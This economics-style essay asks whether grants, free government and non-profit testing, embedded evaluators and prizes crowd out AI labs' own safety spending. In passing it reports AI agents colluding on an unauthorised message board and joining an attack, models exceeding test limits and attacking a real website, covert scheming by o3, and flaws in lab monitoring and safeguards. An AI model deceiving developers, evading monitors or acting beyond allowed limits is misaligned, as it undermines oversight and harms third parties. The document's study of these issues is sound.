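Even so, the compute is just as useful to the people who receive it. Its value to them depends on what they would otherwise have bought. A university group that would spend $10,000 of a $50,000 cash grant on compute and the rest on a research assistant gains less from $50,000 in credits than from the cash. A group that can't run its experiment without large machines may gain far more from credits than from any cash grant it could have hoped to get.

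Safety credits for a university are probably among the gifts with a lower risk of displacement. A general discount on chips lets a lab build a more capable AI system, as in the model by Jensen and colleagues, whereas a professor can't easily divert a safety credit into a lab's next flagship product. The scale is also modest. Anthropic's rough safety compute bill is $356 million for half a year, or nearly $14 million a week, so Nvidia's annual donation, at its stated value, would cover less than four weeks of it.

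Researchers who rely on a lab's credits also need its permission. A lab may decline a proposal that could embarrass it, or suspend an account because an experiment on dangerous behaviour looks like misuse. It can also withdraw an old model before anybody has repeated the experiment. Even if the lab refuses nothing, an academic who wants another year's access may choose a less awkward question. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, largely avoid the problem. Thinking Machines Lab's grants are for research on such models, so a researcher who falls out with the company could continue on other machines. But the most capable models are not open, and some faults may appear only in them.

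### When AI does the research

Compute used to be a secondary cost in much of safety research, after salaries, but this is changing as AI agents take over more of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration from April 2026 in which nine agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on an open-ended safety problem. After 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of compute, they had closed 97 per cent of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week.

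Two people each paid $500,000 a year cost about $19,000 a week. The agents therefore cost about as much as the humans but achieved much more, and almost all the money spent on them went on compute. However, the agents had a score to improve, and much of alignment has no agreed score.

The agents cost $22.50 an hour each to run, so one running around the clock for a year would cost about $197,000. If a researcher paid $500,000 a year supervised ten of them, compute would cost nearly $2 million, or about 80 per cent of the total. These costs help explain why part of Resolution's grant depends on its compute needs, even though it plans no large training runs.

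This shift makes displacement more likely for some kinds of work. A lab that can attack a well-defined problem for $18,000 has little need for a donor's money, and will probably finish the work before a grant is approved. Donors are more likely to add something where progress is hard to score, or where the lab would prefer not to know the answer.

It also means that part of the subsidy may go to the labs. An outside group that uses Claude for automated research has to buy access, unless Anthropic donates it. On the first-half figures, Anthropic would keep about $850,000 of $1 million spent at standard prices after serving costs, or about $660,000 after also deducting marketing and partners' fees. It could spend that money on safety or on its next model. A lab that runs the same agents itself pays only their running costs, so it gets considerably more research per dollar. It can also use models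 that outsiders can't yet buy.

For donors, one advantage of funding AI agents is that a larger grant buys more work as long as chips are available, while extra money for human researchers may just raise the pay of the few who exist. Someone still has to judge the results, so experienced researchers may become even more valuable.

### Whose money it is

Several of the programmes above don't quite fit the definition of a subsidy used here, which is money from outsiders, because labs helped pay for them. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are also backers. Google DeepMind and Google.org helped pay for the multi-agent fund, and the Frontier Model Forum's safety fund pools money from several labs and some philanthropists. The labs' contributions count as their own safety costs, so at most about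 £21 million of the Alignment Project is subsidy.

OpenAI writes that its money doesn't influence which projects the fund chooses and only allows the fund to support more of the proposals that experts had already approved. At the average award, OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects. If the money came from sales, it increased total safety work by funding projects that otherwise wouldn't exist. If it came from the budget for OpenAI's own safety teams, the grant changed who did the research but not how much OpenAI spent on it. In Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, OpenAI's Mia Glaese says the support "complements our internal alignment work", which suggests but doesn't prove that the money came from sales.

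Philanthropy funded by a lab's shares is harder to classify. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. One of the foundation's three programmes, AI Resilience, supports technical ways to reduce AI risks. Paul Christiano, who distinguished paying the alignment tax from reducing it, joined the foundation's board in September 2026.

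Unlike a typical outside funder, the foundation also appoints OpenAI's directors, so it could press the company to spend more on safety instead of making grants. If a grant saves OpenAI $100 million, the foundation's stake gives it a claim on about $26 million of the saving. A donor like Coefficient Giving has no such claim on what a lab saves.

Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares. Their gifts are additional in the sense that they don't come out of the company's budget. But the founders also decide how much the company spends on safety, and Warr's neutrality result suggests that somebody who cares only about total safety spending may treat gifts and company spending as interchangeable. A founder who plans to give $1 billion to outside research next year might feel less need to argue for a larger safety team this year.

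However, a founder who wants more safety research and can get it either through the company or by donating has a financial reason to have the company pay. A founder who owns 2 per cent of the company bears only 2 cents of each dollar it spends on safety, but donating a dollar costs the founder the full dollar. On this reasoning, founders' donations should go mainly to work the company can't do well, such as research that has to be independent of it. It is not known whether they will, because most of the money has yet to arrive.

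There could be a great deal of philanthropic money for AI safety. Stan reports Berger's projection that new AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That figure covers every cause and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI would sell shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so, but OpenAI's chief executive has said it won't this year. Even 5 per cent of the $40 billion would give AI safety $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

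People who got rich at a lab won't necessarily protect it. In *The Flood*, an essay about the politics of lab wealth, Leicht expects many lab employees to spend their money on changing American AI policy, since most of them think the government has handled that policy badly. He worries more that they will find only a handful of advocacy groups to give to.

The grant money is tied to the labs' fortunes. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely leading labs are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on his draft reported an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that established donors such as Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn are also heavily invested in AI.

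A crash would then cut both sources of safety money at once. If labs spend 100 on safety and donors spend 50, and both fall by 80 per cent, the total drops from 150 to 30. If the donors' wealth had nothing to do with AI, the total would drop only to 70. Another commenter thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. That seems right if the crash comes from disappointing technology. If it comes from a price war or a financial panic, the models would be just as dangerous as before, and labs would have less money to make them safe.

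### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be each lab's safety spending by topic, including staff and compute, for a few years before and after a large outside grant. Researchers could then compare spending on topics that donors start to fund with spending on similar topics that they don't. Looking only at how spending changed over time would mislead, because labs are growing so fast that nearly all their budgets rise.

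For instance, a lab might increase its own work on a newly funded topic from 10 units to 12, while its work on comparable topics goes from 10 to 15. It has done 3 units less on the funded topic than expected. If donors paid for 4 units, c is 0.75, even though the lab's spending went up. Truly comparable topics are hard to find, since donors tend to choose the ones they expect labs to neglect.

Rejected proposals offer another test, similar to the one Howell used for energy grants. The Alignment Project's reviewers approved more proposals than the original budget could cover. Researchers could take proposals that narrowly missed funding and check a year later whether a lab had done equivalent work. If labs had done so for 3 out of 10, roughly 30 per cent of the funded projects might have happened without the grants. This test would need only the funder's records and the labs' publications,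 but it would miss any work the labs didn't publish.

Anthropic's figures for July are a start, and the company says it will publish such measurements regularly. A single week can't show a response to subsidy, but two years of weekly figures might, particularly if they covered the months around the grant to Resolution. Other labs would have to count in the same way, for which there is no standard method yet, and avoid relabelling ordinary product work as safety. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor these numbers, which would make relabelling harder if the evaluators can see the underlying records.

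## Does free outside testing change what labs do?

Outside testers need access to a lab's model, often before its public release, whereas researchers with grants can work without any lab's cooperation. The lab learns from the tests what is wrong with its model and has to decide how to respond. Labs and testers sometimes publish accounts of that response, so there is more direct evidence about testing than about grants.

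### How a government test works

Government testing in Britain and the United States relies on voluntary agreements with labs. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American ones in 2024, and in May 2026 CAISI, the US safety institute, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. (The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) The lab gives the testers a model, usually before release and often with some or all of its safeguards removed. Removing safeguards lets the testers see what the model can do, such as help someone break into a computer network. In other tests, the safeguards stay on and the testers look for ways around them.

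The American tests focus on threats to national security. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some tests can run on classified systems. The lab and the government see the results, but the public sees only what one of them publishes. Neither country's institute charges the lab or can stop it from releasing the model.

Private companies sometimes help write the tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US centre. The answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tried the questions on about 30 advanced models, which mostly answered even when they had recognised a possible danger. Scale keeps the questions secret so that labs can't train their models on them. Under this kind of agreement, a federal agency may contribute staff and facilities but not money,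 so Scale presumably paid for its own share.

The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would put the British institute's budget at around $80 million, or £60 million. Britain added £120 million in October 2026, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. That is about two years of the institute's current budget. The institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The US centre is much smaller and has trouble recruiting because the experts it needs can earn more in industry. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill in Congress would double the centre's budget to $20 million, though the bill's sponsor thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million.

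These budgets limit how much money free testing can save the labs. The US centre had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026, on total funding of about $26 million since October 2023. Even if it had spent all of that on evaluations, they would have cost at most about $650,000 each on average. The two institutes together have around $90 million a year for all their work, while Anthropic's safety compute alone costs $710 million a year, on a rough estimate from its July figures.

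Free outside testing is more likely to affect labs through what it reveals than through the money it saves them. A test could be worth more to a lab than it costs the government, since labs pay higher salaries and can't buy classified knowledge of weapons. But even if labs cut their own safety spending by the tests' full value, most of their safety budgets would remain.

### Flaws that outsiders found

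The institutes have found flaws that labs then fixed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that, after the July release of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the customer, the US centre had found two security flaws in it. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK institute had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and some of those reports led to changes. Anthropic reported the same month that government testers had found a general way around its safeguards, and that it had redesigned the safeguards instead of patching the one flaw. These accounts of what each lab changed come from the labs themselves.

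Outsiders also changed OpenAI's preparations for gpt-oss, a model it released in August 2025 for anyone to download and modify. OpenAI ran its own experiments to learn how dangerous the model could become if somebody retrained it to cause harm, and asked outsiders to review its methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that their comments led to changes in the final procedure, and that OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions. OpenAI had delayed the release in July to run more safety tests, but Sam Altman's announcement of the delay didn't mention the reviewers.

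Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, worked with OpenAI to test for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They found the problem in models already on sale. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the o3 model took covert actions in 13 per cent of cases, and that a new training method reduced this to 0.4 per cent in an experimental version. Some serious failures remained, and part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

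In early 2026 a staff member at METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester's own account, METR (2026), reports that this turned up several new vulnerabilities and that Anthropic has since patched some but not all of them. None of them seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published assessment of the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model.

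METR also reviewed Anthropic's written argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated AI research. The review took some work from Anthropic, which answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR five passages it had removed from the public text, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. After the review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report. A clearer report would help outsiders judge the risk but wouldn't by itself make the models safer.

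The largest published findings about a lab's internal problems came after the breach at Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research obtained more than 1,000 uncensored records of what OpenAI's agents had done. TechFeed reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. But the investigators spent only six days on site and had AI agents do much of the reading, though they considered the agents' judgement much worse than a human researcher's.

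A separate review of OpenAI's monitoring that summer found flaws that OpenAI later told METR and Redwood it had patched. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary.

None of these findings is known to have delayed a release. Many concerned products already on sale or systems for internal use, so there was often no release to delay. Labs also seem able to fix many flaws quickly, which is good for safety but means that free testing has so far put little visible pressure on release dates.

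The published cases probably make labs look more responsive than they are, because a lab has much more reason to publicise a flaw it fixed quickly than one it left alone. Suppose testers report 100 flaws and the lab fixes 60. If it publicises 30 of the fixed flaws and only one of the others, the public will see a repair rate of 97 per cent instead of 60.

### Do labs test less?

No lab has announced that it stopped testing for a danger because a government or non-profit now tests for it. Labs generally describe outside tests as an addition to their own. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI called the outside tests of o3 "an additional layer of validation". OpenAI also writes that independent evaluations "supplement" those it runs under its Preparedness Framework. A company would probably say this whether or not it was true, so these statements are weak evidence.

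OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss is better evidence. Few outsiders have the computing power and expertise to run the necessary experiments, so OpenAI couldn't easily hand them over. It paid for the experiments itself, and outsiders checked them. OpenAI was also extending its monitoring while METR and Redwood reviewed it, although the Hugging Face breach is a more obvious reason for that than the review.

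There is some evidence that outside tests replace work that labs would otherwise have to do. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped write several automated tests that Anthropic used to assess whether Claude Mythos Preview could help people make biological weapons, according to *SecureBio*, a summary based on the model's published documentation. OpenAI has also used SecureBio's virology test. Without SecureBio, each lab would have had to write its own tests or find another supplier. But relying on outside tests needn't make either lab less safe, and a common test makes their models easier to compare.

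In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside groups had to test its models from months to days. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports that METR had less time with o3 than with an earlier model, and that OpenAI denied compromising on safety. The cuts look more like the effect of competition between labs than of outside tests replacing OpenAI's own, because in that case outsiders should have received more time as staff received less.

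A free outside test can raise a lab's safety spending while reducing the lab's own testing. Suppose a free test costs the government $500,000. The lab cancels $200,000 of similar tests, then spends $600,000 fixing what the government found. Its own safety spending has risen by $400,000, so c is −0.8, and total safety spending has risen by $900,000. But because the lab has cut its own testing, there may be nobody looking for new flaws if the government stops.

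Relying on free outside testing could become a practical problem in the United States. ABC News reports that the US centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. If the centre stopped testing, a lab that had come to rely on it would have to rebuild its own tests, and the public would find it hard to tell whether the centre or the lab was still testing.

A good test result might also encourage a lab to release a model sooner. AI companies and the Trump administration promote outside evaluation partly as a way to make AI safer without slowing it down, which appeals to labs competing with each other. There is no documented case of a lab taking more risk because of a good result from a free test, but labs rarely explain their release decisions in enough detail for outsiders to tell.

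### Tests that caused incidents

Outside testing can create new work for labs when the tests go wrong. In July 2026 the UK institute was testing models' hacking ability in simulated networks, with some safeguards turned off and access to the internet. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute found 19 events in which models from two labs went beyond the limits of the test. Two of the events involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it on 28 July. It told OpenAI on 3 August.

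In another test, run by the security company Irregular, a setup mistake connected OpenAI's models to the internet. One model attacked a real website whose address happened to match the fictional target's. Irregular paused its tests, and OpenAI promised to review how it approves and supervises risky tests by outsiders.

Both incidents led to more safety work, which would make c lower, but some of that work only repaired a problem the testing had created. They also show that a free test can harm people who are neither the lab nor the tester. Better isolation would reduce that risk, but the institutes could then afford fewer tests unless labs provided the secure machines.

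### Evaluators inside the labs

Non-profits do much of the outside testing that governments don't. METR gets its money from individuals, foundations and public bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but accepts free use of their models. Transluce, another non-profit, also takes no payment for its current work at OpenAI. Redwood's grant comes from Coefficient Giving.

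Labs pay for some outside testing, so not all of it is a subsidy. OpenAI offers to pay all the outside groups that assess its models, in cash or in credits for using the models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the result.

Since September 2026, the leading labs have begun to let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team had access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company computers and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't access customer data, confidential legal advice or the models' architecture. Clubic reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team learns.

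METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without permission. Anthropic can remove only information in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, but may not reveal what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access, and only METR has reached the highest.

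OpenAI's scheme is narrower. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. Each has a specific task, and OpenAI can request redactions and publication delays.

| Evaluator and lab | Main task | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Narrow redactions that METR may criticise |
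| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Redactions, and OpenAI must confirm information from staff unless Apollo can prove it independently |
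| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions, and no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and correcting models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access doesn't amount to that. Its staff have six weeks, from early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests to see more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replies in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects the relationships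 to deepen.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual evaluators and chooses which employees they may talk to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. METR's task is also smaller than METR had proposed. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He also reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

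The limits on publication affect who benefits from the subsidy. If donors pay Transluce's salaries and it finds a flaw in a model that only OpenAI uses, OpenAI gets the information but the public doesn't. The full report also goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could press the company to act. But a donor who wanted to inform voters, regulators or other labs would have paid for something closer to private consulting.

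Transluce's review of OpenAI's tests may still be worth a donor's money. Transluce will examine whether the tests detect deception, and a weakness in them could affect every later model. OpenAI might not have asked for the review if it had needed to pay the full price. OpenAI is also covering compute and office space, so the donors are paying for only part of the work.

### Who should pay the tester

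A tester who depends on a lab for income has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture is a particularly clear example. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore has a business relationship to protect as well as a fee.

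Anthropic accepts that its funding arrangement with Accenture isn't ideal. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that the company wants governments or a shared pool to provide the money in the long run. On the day of that announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter on what independence requires. They would allow a lab to pay its evaluator only if the payment didn't depend on the findings and the evaluator did no other significant business with the lab. Accenture doesn't seem to meet the second condition.

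If governments or donors pay for outside testing, the lab saves money, but for a small team the amount hardly matters. If each of METR's six people at Anthropic costs $500,000 a year, donors spend $3 million a year, or about 0.4 per cent of the rough estimate for Anthropic's safety compute. Even if Anthropic would otherwise have paid the whole sum, the savings would be too small to train a new model, so paying this much for the testers' independence seems worthwhile.

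The Accenture programme, by contrast, involves a promise of at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year, more than twice the UK institute's annual budget. Anthropic has already agreed to pay its share, so if a government paid instead, nearly all the money would replace private spending. The public would gain independence but little additional testing. A levy on labs could pay for the same independence without saving them money.

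Public money does not guarantee independence either. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the US centre's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House, and critics fear that politicians could soften findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties could bring the centre more money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding, which suggests that at least one lab expects to gain from more government testing.

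An evaluator that refuses a lab's money can still be dependent in other ways. METR needs labs to give it access, and a lab can choose a different evaluator next year. David Sacks and other critics have also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. A legal right of access would help with the first problem, and stricter conflict-of-interest rules would help with the second.

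An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that it matters who chooses the tester as well as who pays. Factories there used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 on a trial that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

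AI labs could pay into a similar pool, with a government or other independent body choosing the testers. This would be harder to run than the Gujarat scheme, because so few organisations can assess an advanced model that random assignment would often pick the same ones. Chimney emissions are also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model might deceive its developers. But a second team could repeat a sample of the tests, and labs would have less power to reward a friendly evaluator with more work.

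### Records that would settle it

To find out whether free testing adds to safety, researchers would need a record of each test and what followed. It should show which model the testers used and for how long, what they looked for, what they found and when they told the lab. It should also show whether the lab fixed any flaws, who checked the fixes and whether the release date changed. Testers could publish the number and seriousness of the flaws while keeping dangerous details secret. They could delay publication if even mentioning an unfixed flaw would be risky.

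To test for crowding out, researchers would need labs to publish the staff hours and compute they spend on their own tests for each type of danger. Researchers could then compare topics, as they might for grants, starting with the May 2026 agreements. If Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cut their own tests for hacking and weapons after the US centre began testing their models, but kept testing for other dangers, that would suggest the centre's testing had replaced some of their own.

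Outside testers are starting to publish some of this information. In 2026, METR published a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its best internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states whether redactions hid anything important to its conclusions. Transluce plans to publish what access it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its findings. If Transluce also recorded which of OpenAI's tests changed afterwards, it could check whether the changes had lasted when it returns in early 2027.

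## Do labs use the results of prizes and donor-funded tools?

When an outside tester finds a flaw in a lab's model, the lab at least knows the flaw is its problem. Nothing similar prompts a lab to use a donor-funded method or tool. The lab has to notice it, decide it is worth the trouble and fit it into its own systems. If no lab does, the donor has added to safety research without making any lab's model safer.

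### How labs choose safety measures

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* starts from a lab that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. If the lab trades the two efficiently, it chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness it gives up. A lab might do this because it shares safety researchers' worries but has a rival close behind, or because safety-minded employees can bargain for changes up to some total loss of usefulness and pick the ones they think do the most good.

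Suppose such a lab will give up at most 10 per cent of its computing power. Isolating its AI agents more strictly would take 5 per cent and lower the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Monitoring them would take 6 per cent and lower the chance by 1 point. The lab can't do both within its limit, so it chooses isolation. If a donor pays for research that reduces the computing power needed for monitoring to 3 per cent, the lab will adopt both without anyone having to persuade it.

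A lab under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff may look for the cheapest way to satisfy them. If these critics want a published safety report and have never heard of monitoring, halving the cost of monitoring may not lead the lab to adopt it. A donor would then do better to make a valuable measure easy for outsiders to check, or to explain to the critics why they should ask for it. Redwood Research has favoured AI control (the containment of untrustworthy models) partly because outsiders can check it more reliably than alignment, so it is more likely to succeed at a lab that isn't sincerely trying.

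In theory, a law capping the risk a lab may impose would restore the efficient case, because the lab would look for the cheapest way to comply. Redwood thinks such a law is unlikely and expects that labs' risk assessments under it would be wrong.

Redwood expects both kinds of behaviour. According to the essay, cheap techniques that a few people inside a lab can install still have a place, but its author has become more interested in pushing labs to accept bigger costs. One commenter doubts that cheap safeguards will last, because models that are good at hacking could attack the monitoring software.

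### Prizes

A grant pays researchers before they start, so the funder loses the money if the project fails. With a prize, the entrants bear that risk. A team with a one-in-ten chance of winning $1 million can spend up to $100,000 without expecting a loss on average, but only if it can afford to lose that much.

Delaney writes in *AI safety prizes* that prizes work best when nobody can predict who will succeed and a correct answer is easy to recognise. But they encourage teams to keep useful results to themselves, so rivals waste effort on the same intermediate steps, and they may reward work that would have happened anyway. Delaney suggests limiting some prizes to people outside the leading labs, who are likely to care more about the money.

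In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that then consisted of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, offered prizes for ideas about "eliciting latent knowledge". This means getting a model to answer honestly when it knows something its trainers can't check. For example, a model might be watching a diamond through a camera when a thief takes it and puts a convincing picture in front of the lens. The model may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but if people graded its answers from the camera feed, it may have learned to give the answer they would believe.

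In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center asked for a training strategy that survived every counterexample it had found so far. Entrants only had to force the centre to come up with a new counterexample, not solve the problem. If several people sent in similar ideas, the centre could publish the idea along with a counterexample that later entries had to deal with, which saved some duplicated effort. The centre acknowledged that the rules were not fully precise and that awards were at its discretion.

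The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for its ELK contest. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. No lab has reported adopting a winning proposal, but adoption may be a harsh test. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explains that the contest existed mostly to find people the centre might hire, and it was fairly cheap for that purpose if it found one or two good researchers.

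SafeBench, a competition for new safety tests, has a much better record of adoption. It opened in March 2024 with a deadline of February 2025, according to *USD250k in Prizes SafeBench Competition Announcement*. The non-profit Center for AI Safety ran it with money from Schmidt Sciences, a foundation. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 entries and eight winners, three of which received $50,000 each and five $20,000 each.

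One of the top winners was Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises. Anthropic and the British and American safety institutes had used it before the judges announced the winners in April 2025. In August 2025, xAI used Cybench and two other winners, AgentDojo and BioLP-bench, in its safety assessment of its Grok 4 model. AgentDojo tests whether hidden instructions in a document or web page can hijack an AI agent, and BioLP-bench tests whether a model can find mistakes in biological laboratory procedures.

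It is less clear that the prize caused any of this. Cybench's developers published it in August 2024, and labs started using it before it won a prize. The competition was already open by then, so the hope of winning may have encouraged the developers, but people would probably have used a good set of hacking exercises anyway.

Cybench also became too easy for Anthropic's best models less than a year after its prize. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports a perfect score, and Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative about those models.

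DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a much larger prize, the AI Cyber Challenge. Teams had to build systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. CyberScoop reports that 90 teams competed for seven places in the final. DARPA (2024) gave each finalist $2 million, and the top three later won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, for a total of $22.5 million.

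In the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, or 68 per cent of the total. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied repairs for 11 of these. Each task cost about $152 on average. All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open-source software, and DARPA and its health counterpart added $1.4 million in prizes for putting the technology into important real-world software.

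Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for this contest's final, and the teams built their systems on the labs' models. No lab has reported using a winning system on its own code. In October 2025, two months after the final, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced its own AI agent for finding and repairing security flaws. The prize may still have been good value, because maintainers of public software can rarely afford such help and suffer when someone uses AI to attack them. But the benefit goes mainly to those maintainers, and there is little sign that the prize lowered any lab's safety costs.

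The best-documented prize of 2026 is small and rewards existing research on corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, describes awards totaling $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September to about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams. Rubi Hudson's work on constructing goals that accept later changes received $14,000. Harms chose the winners alone and hopes to award over $60,000 more in December.

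These prizes reward work already done, so they can't have caused it, but researchers who expect more prizes may choose the topic next year. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised at least $200,000 for the year, about half for prizes and half for grants. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* reports more than 100 grant applications requesting about $2.5 million in total. Eight applications received a total of $132,000. No lab has reported using a result from the prizes or the grants, but the fund is only a few months old.

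### Promising to pay for use

The winner of an ordinary prize gets the money even if nobody uses the invention, whereas under an advance market commitment, donors pay only as customers buy the product. The main example is a pilot for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. According to NBER's *Price Guarantee Spurred Vaccine Development for Poor Nations*, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to the pilot in 2007.

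The difficulty was what economists call hold-up. A company has to pay for research and a factory before it sells any doses. Once it has spent the money, a buyer can offer barely more than the cost of making each dose, and the company is better off accepting than selling nothing. A company that foresees this won't build the factory. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) models the commitment as a solution to this problem.

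In the pilot, companies promised to supply vaccine to poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and donors paid an extra $3.50 a dose for roughly the first fifth of the supply. The extra payment made it worthwhile to build the factories, and the price cap kept the vaccine affordable afterwards. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that companies developed three vaccines, which reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of reviews of that paper, recommends further checks on its estimates.

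A safety tool for labs could face even worse hold-up because there are few buyers. Suppose a monitoring tool costs $6 million to build and is worth $2 million to each of five labs. Once the tool exists, each lab might bargain the price down to $200,000. A developer who expects to receive only $1 million in total won't build it. If a donor promises an extra $1.2 million for each lab that adopts the tool, the developer would receive $7 million if all five adopt it, which is more than the tool costs to build.

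If only two labs adopt the tool, the donor pays $2.4 million and the developer loses $3.2 million, so the developer has a strong reason to find out what labs want before building anything. This is the method's main advantage for safety, since neither grants nor ordinary prizes penalise a developer for making something that labs ignore. But the donor would need to define adoption carefully, because the developer could collect the money for a tool that a lab installed but never turned on.

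Defining the product is even harder. Doctors can measure whether a vaccine protects children against particular strains, and pneumococcal vaccines already existed or were close to approval when the donors made their pledge. Nobody can write a comparable specification for an aligned model, because a model that behaves well in every test may be safe, or may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested.

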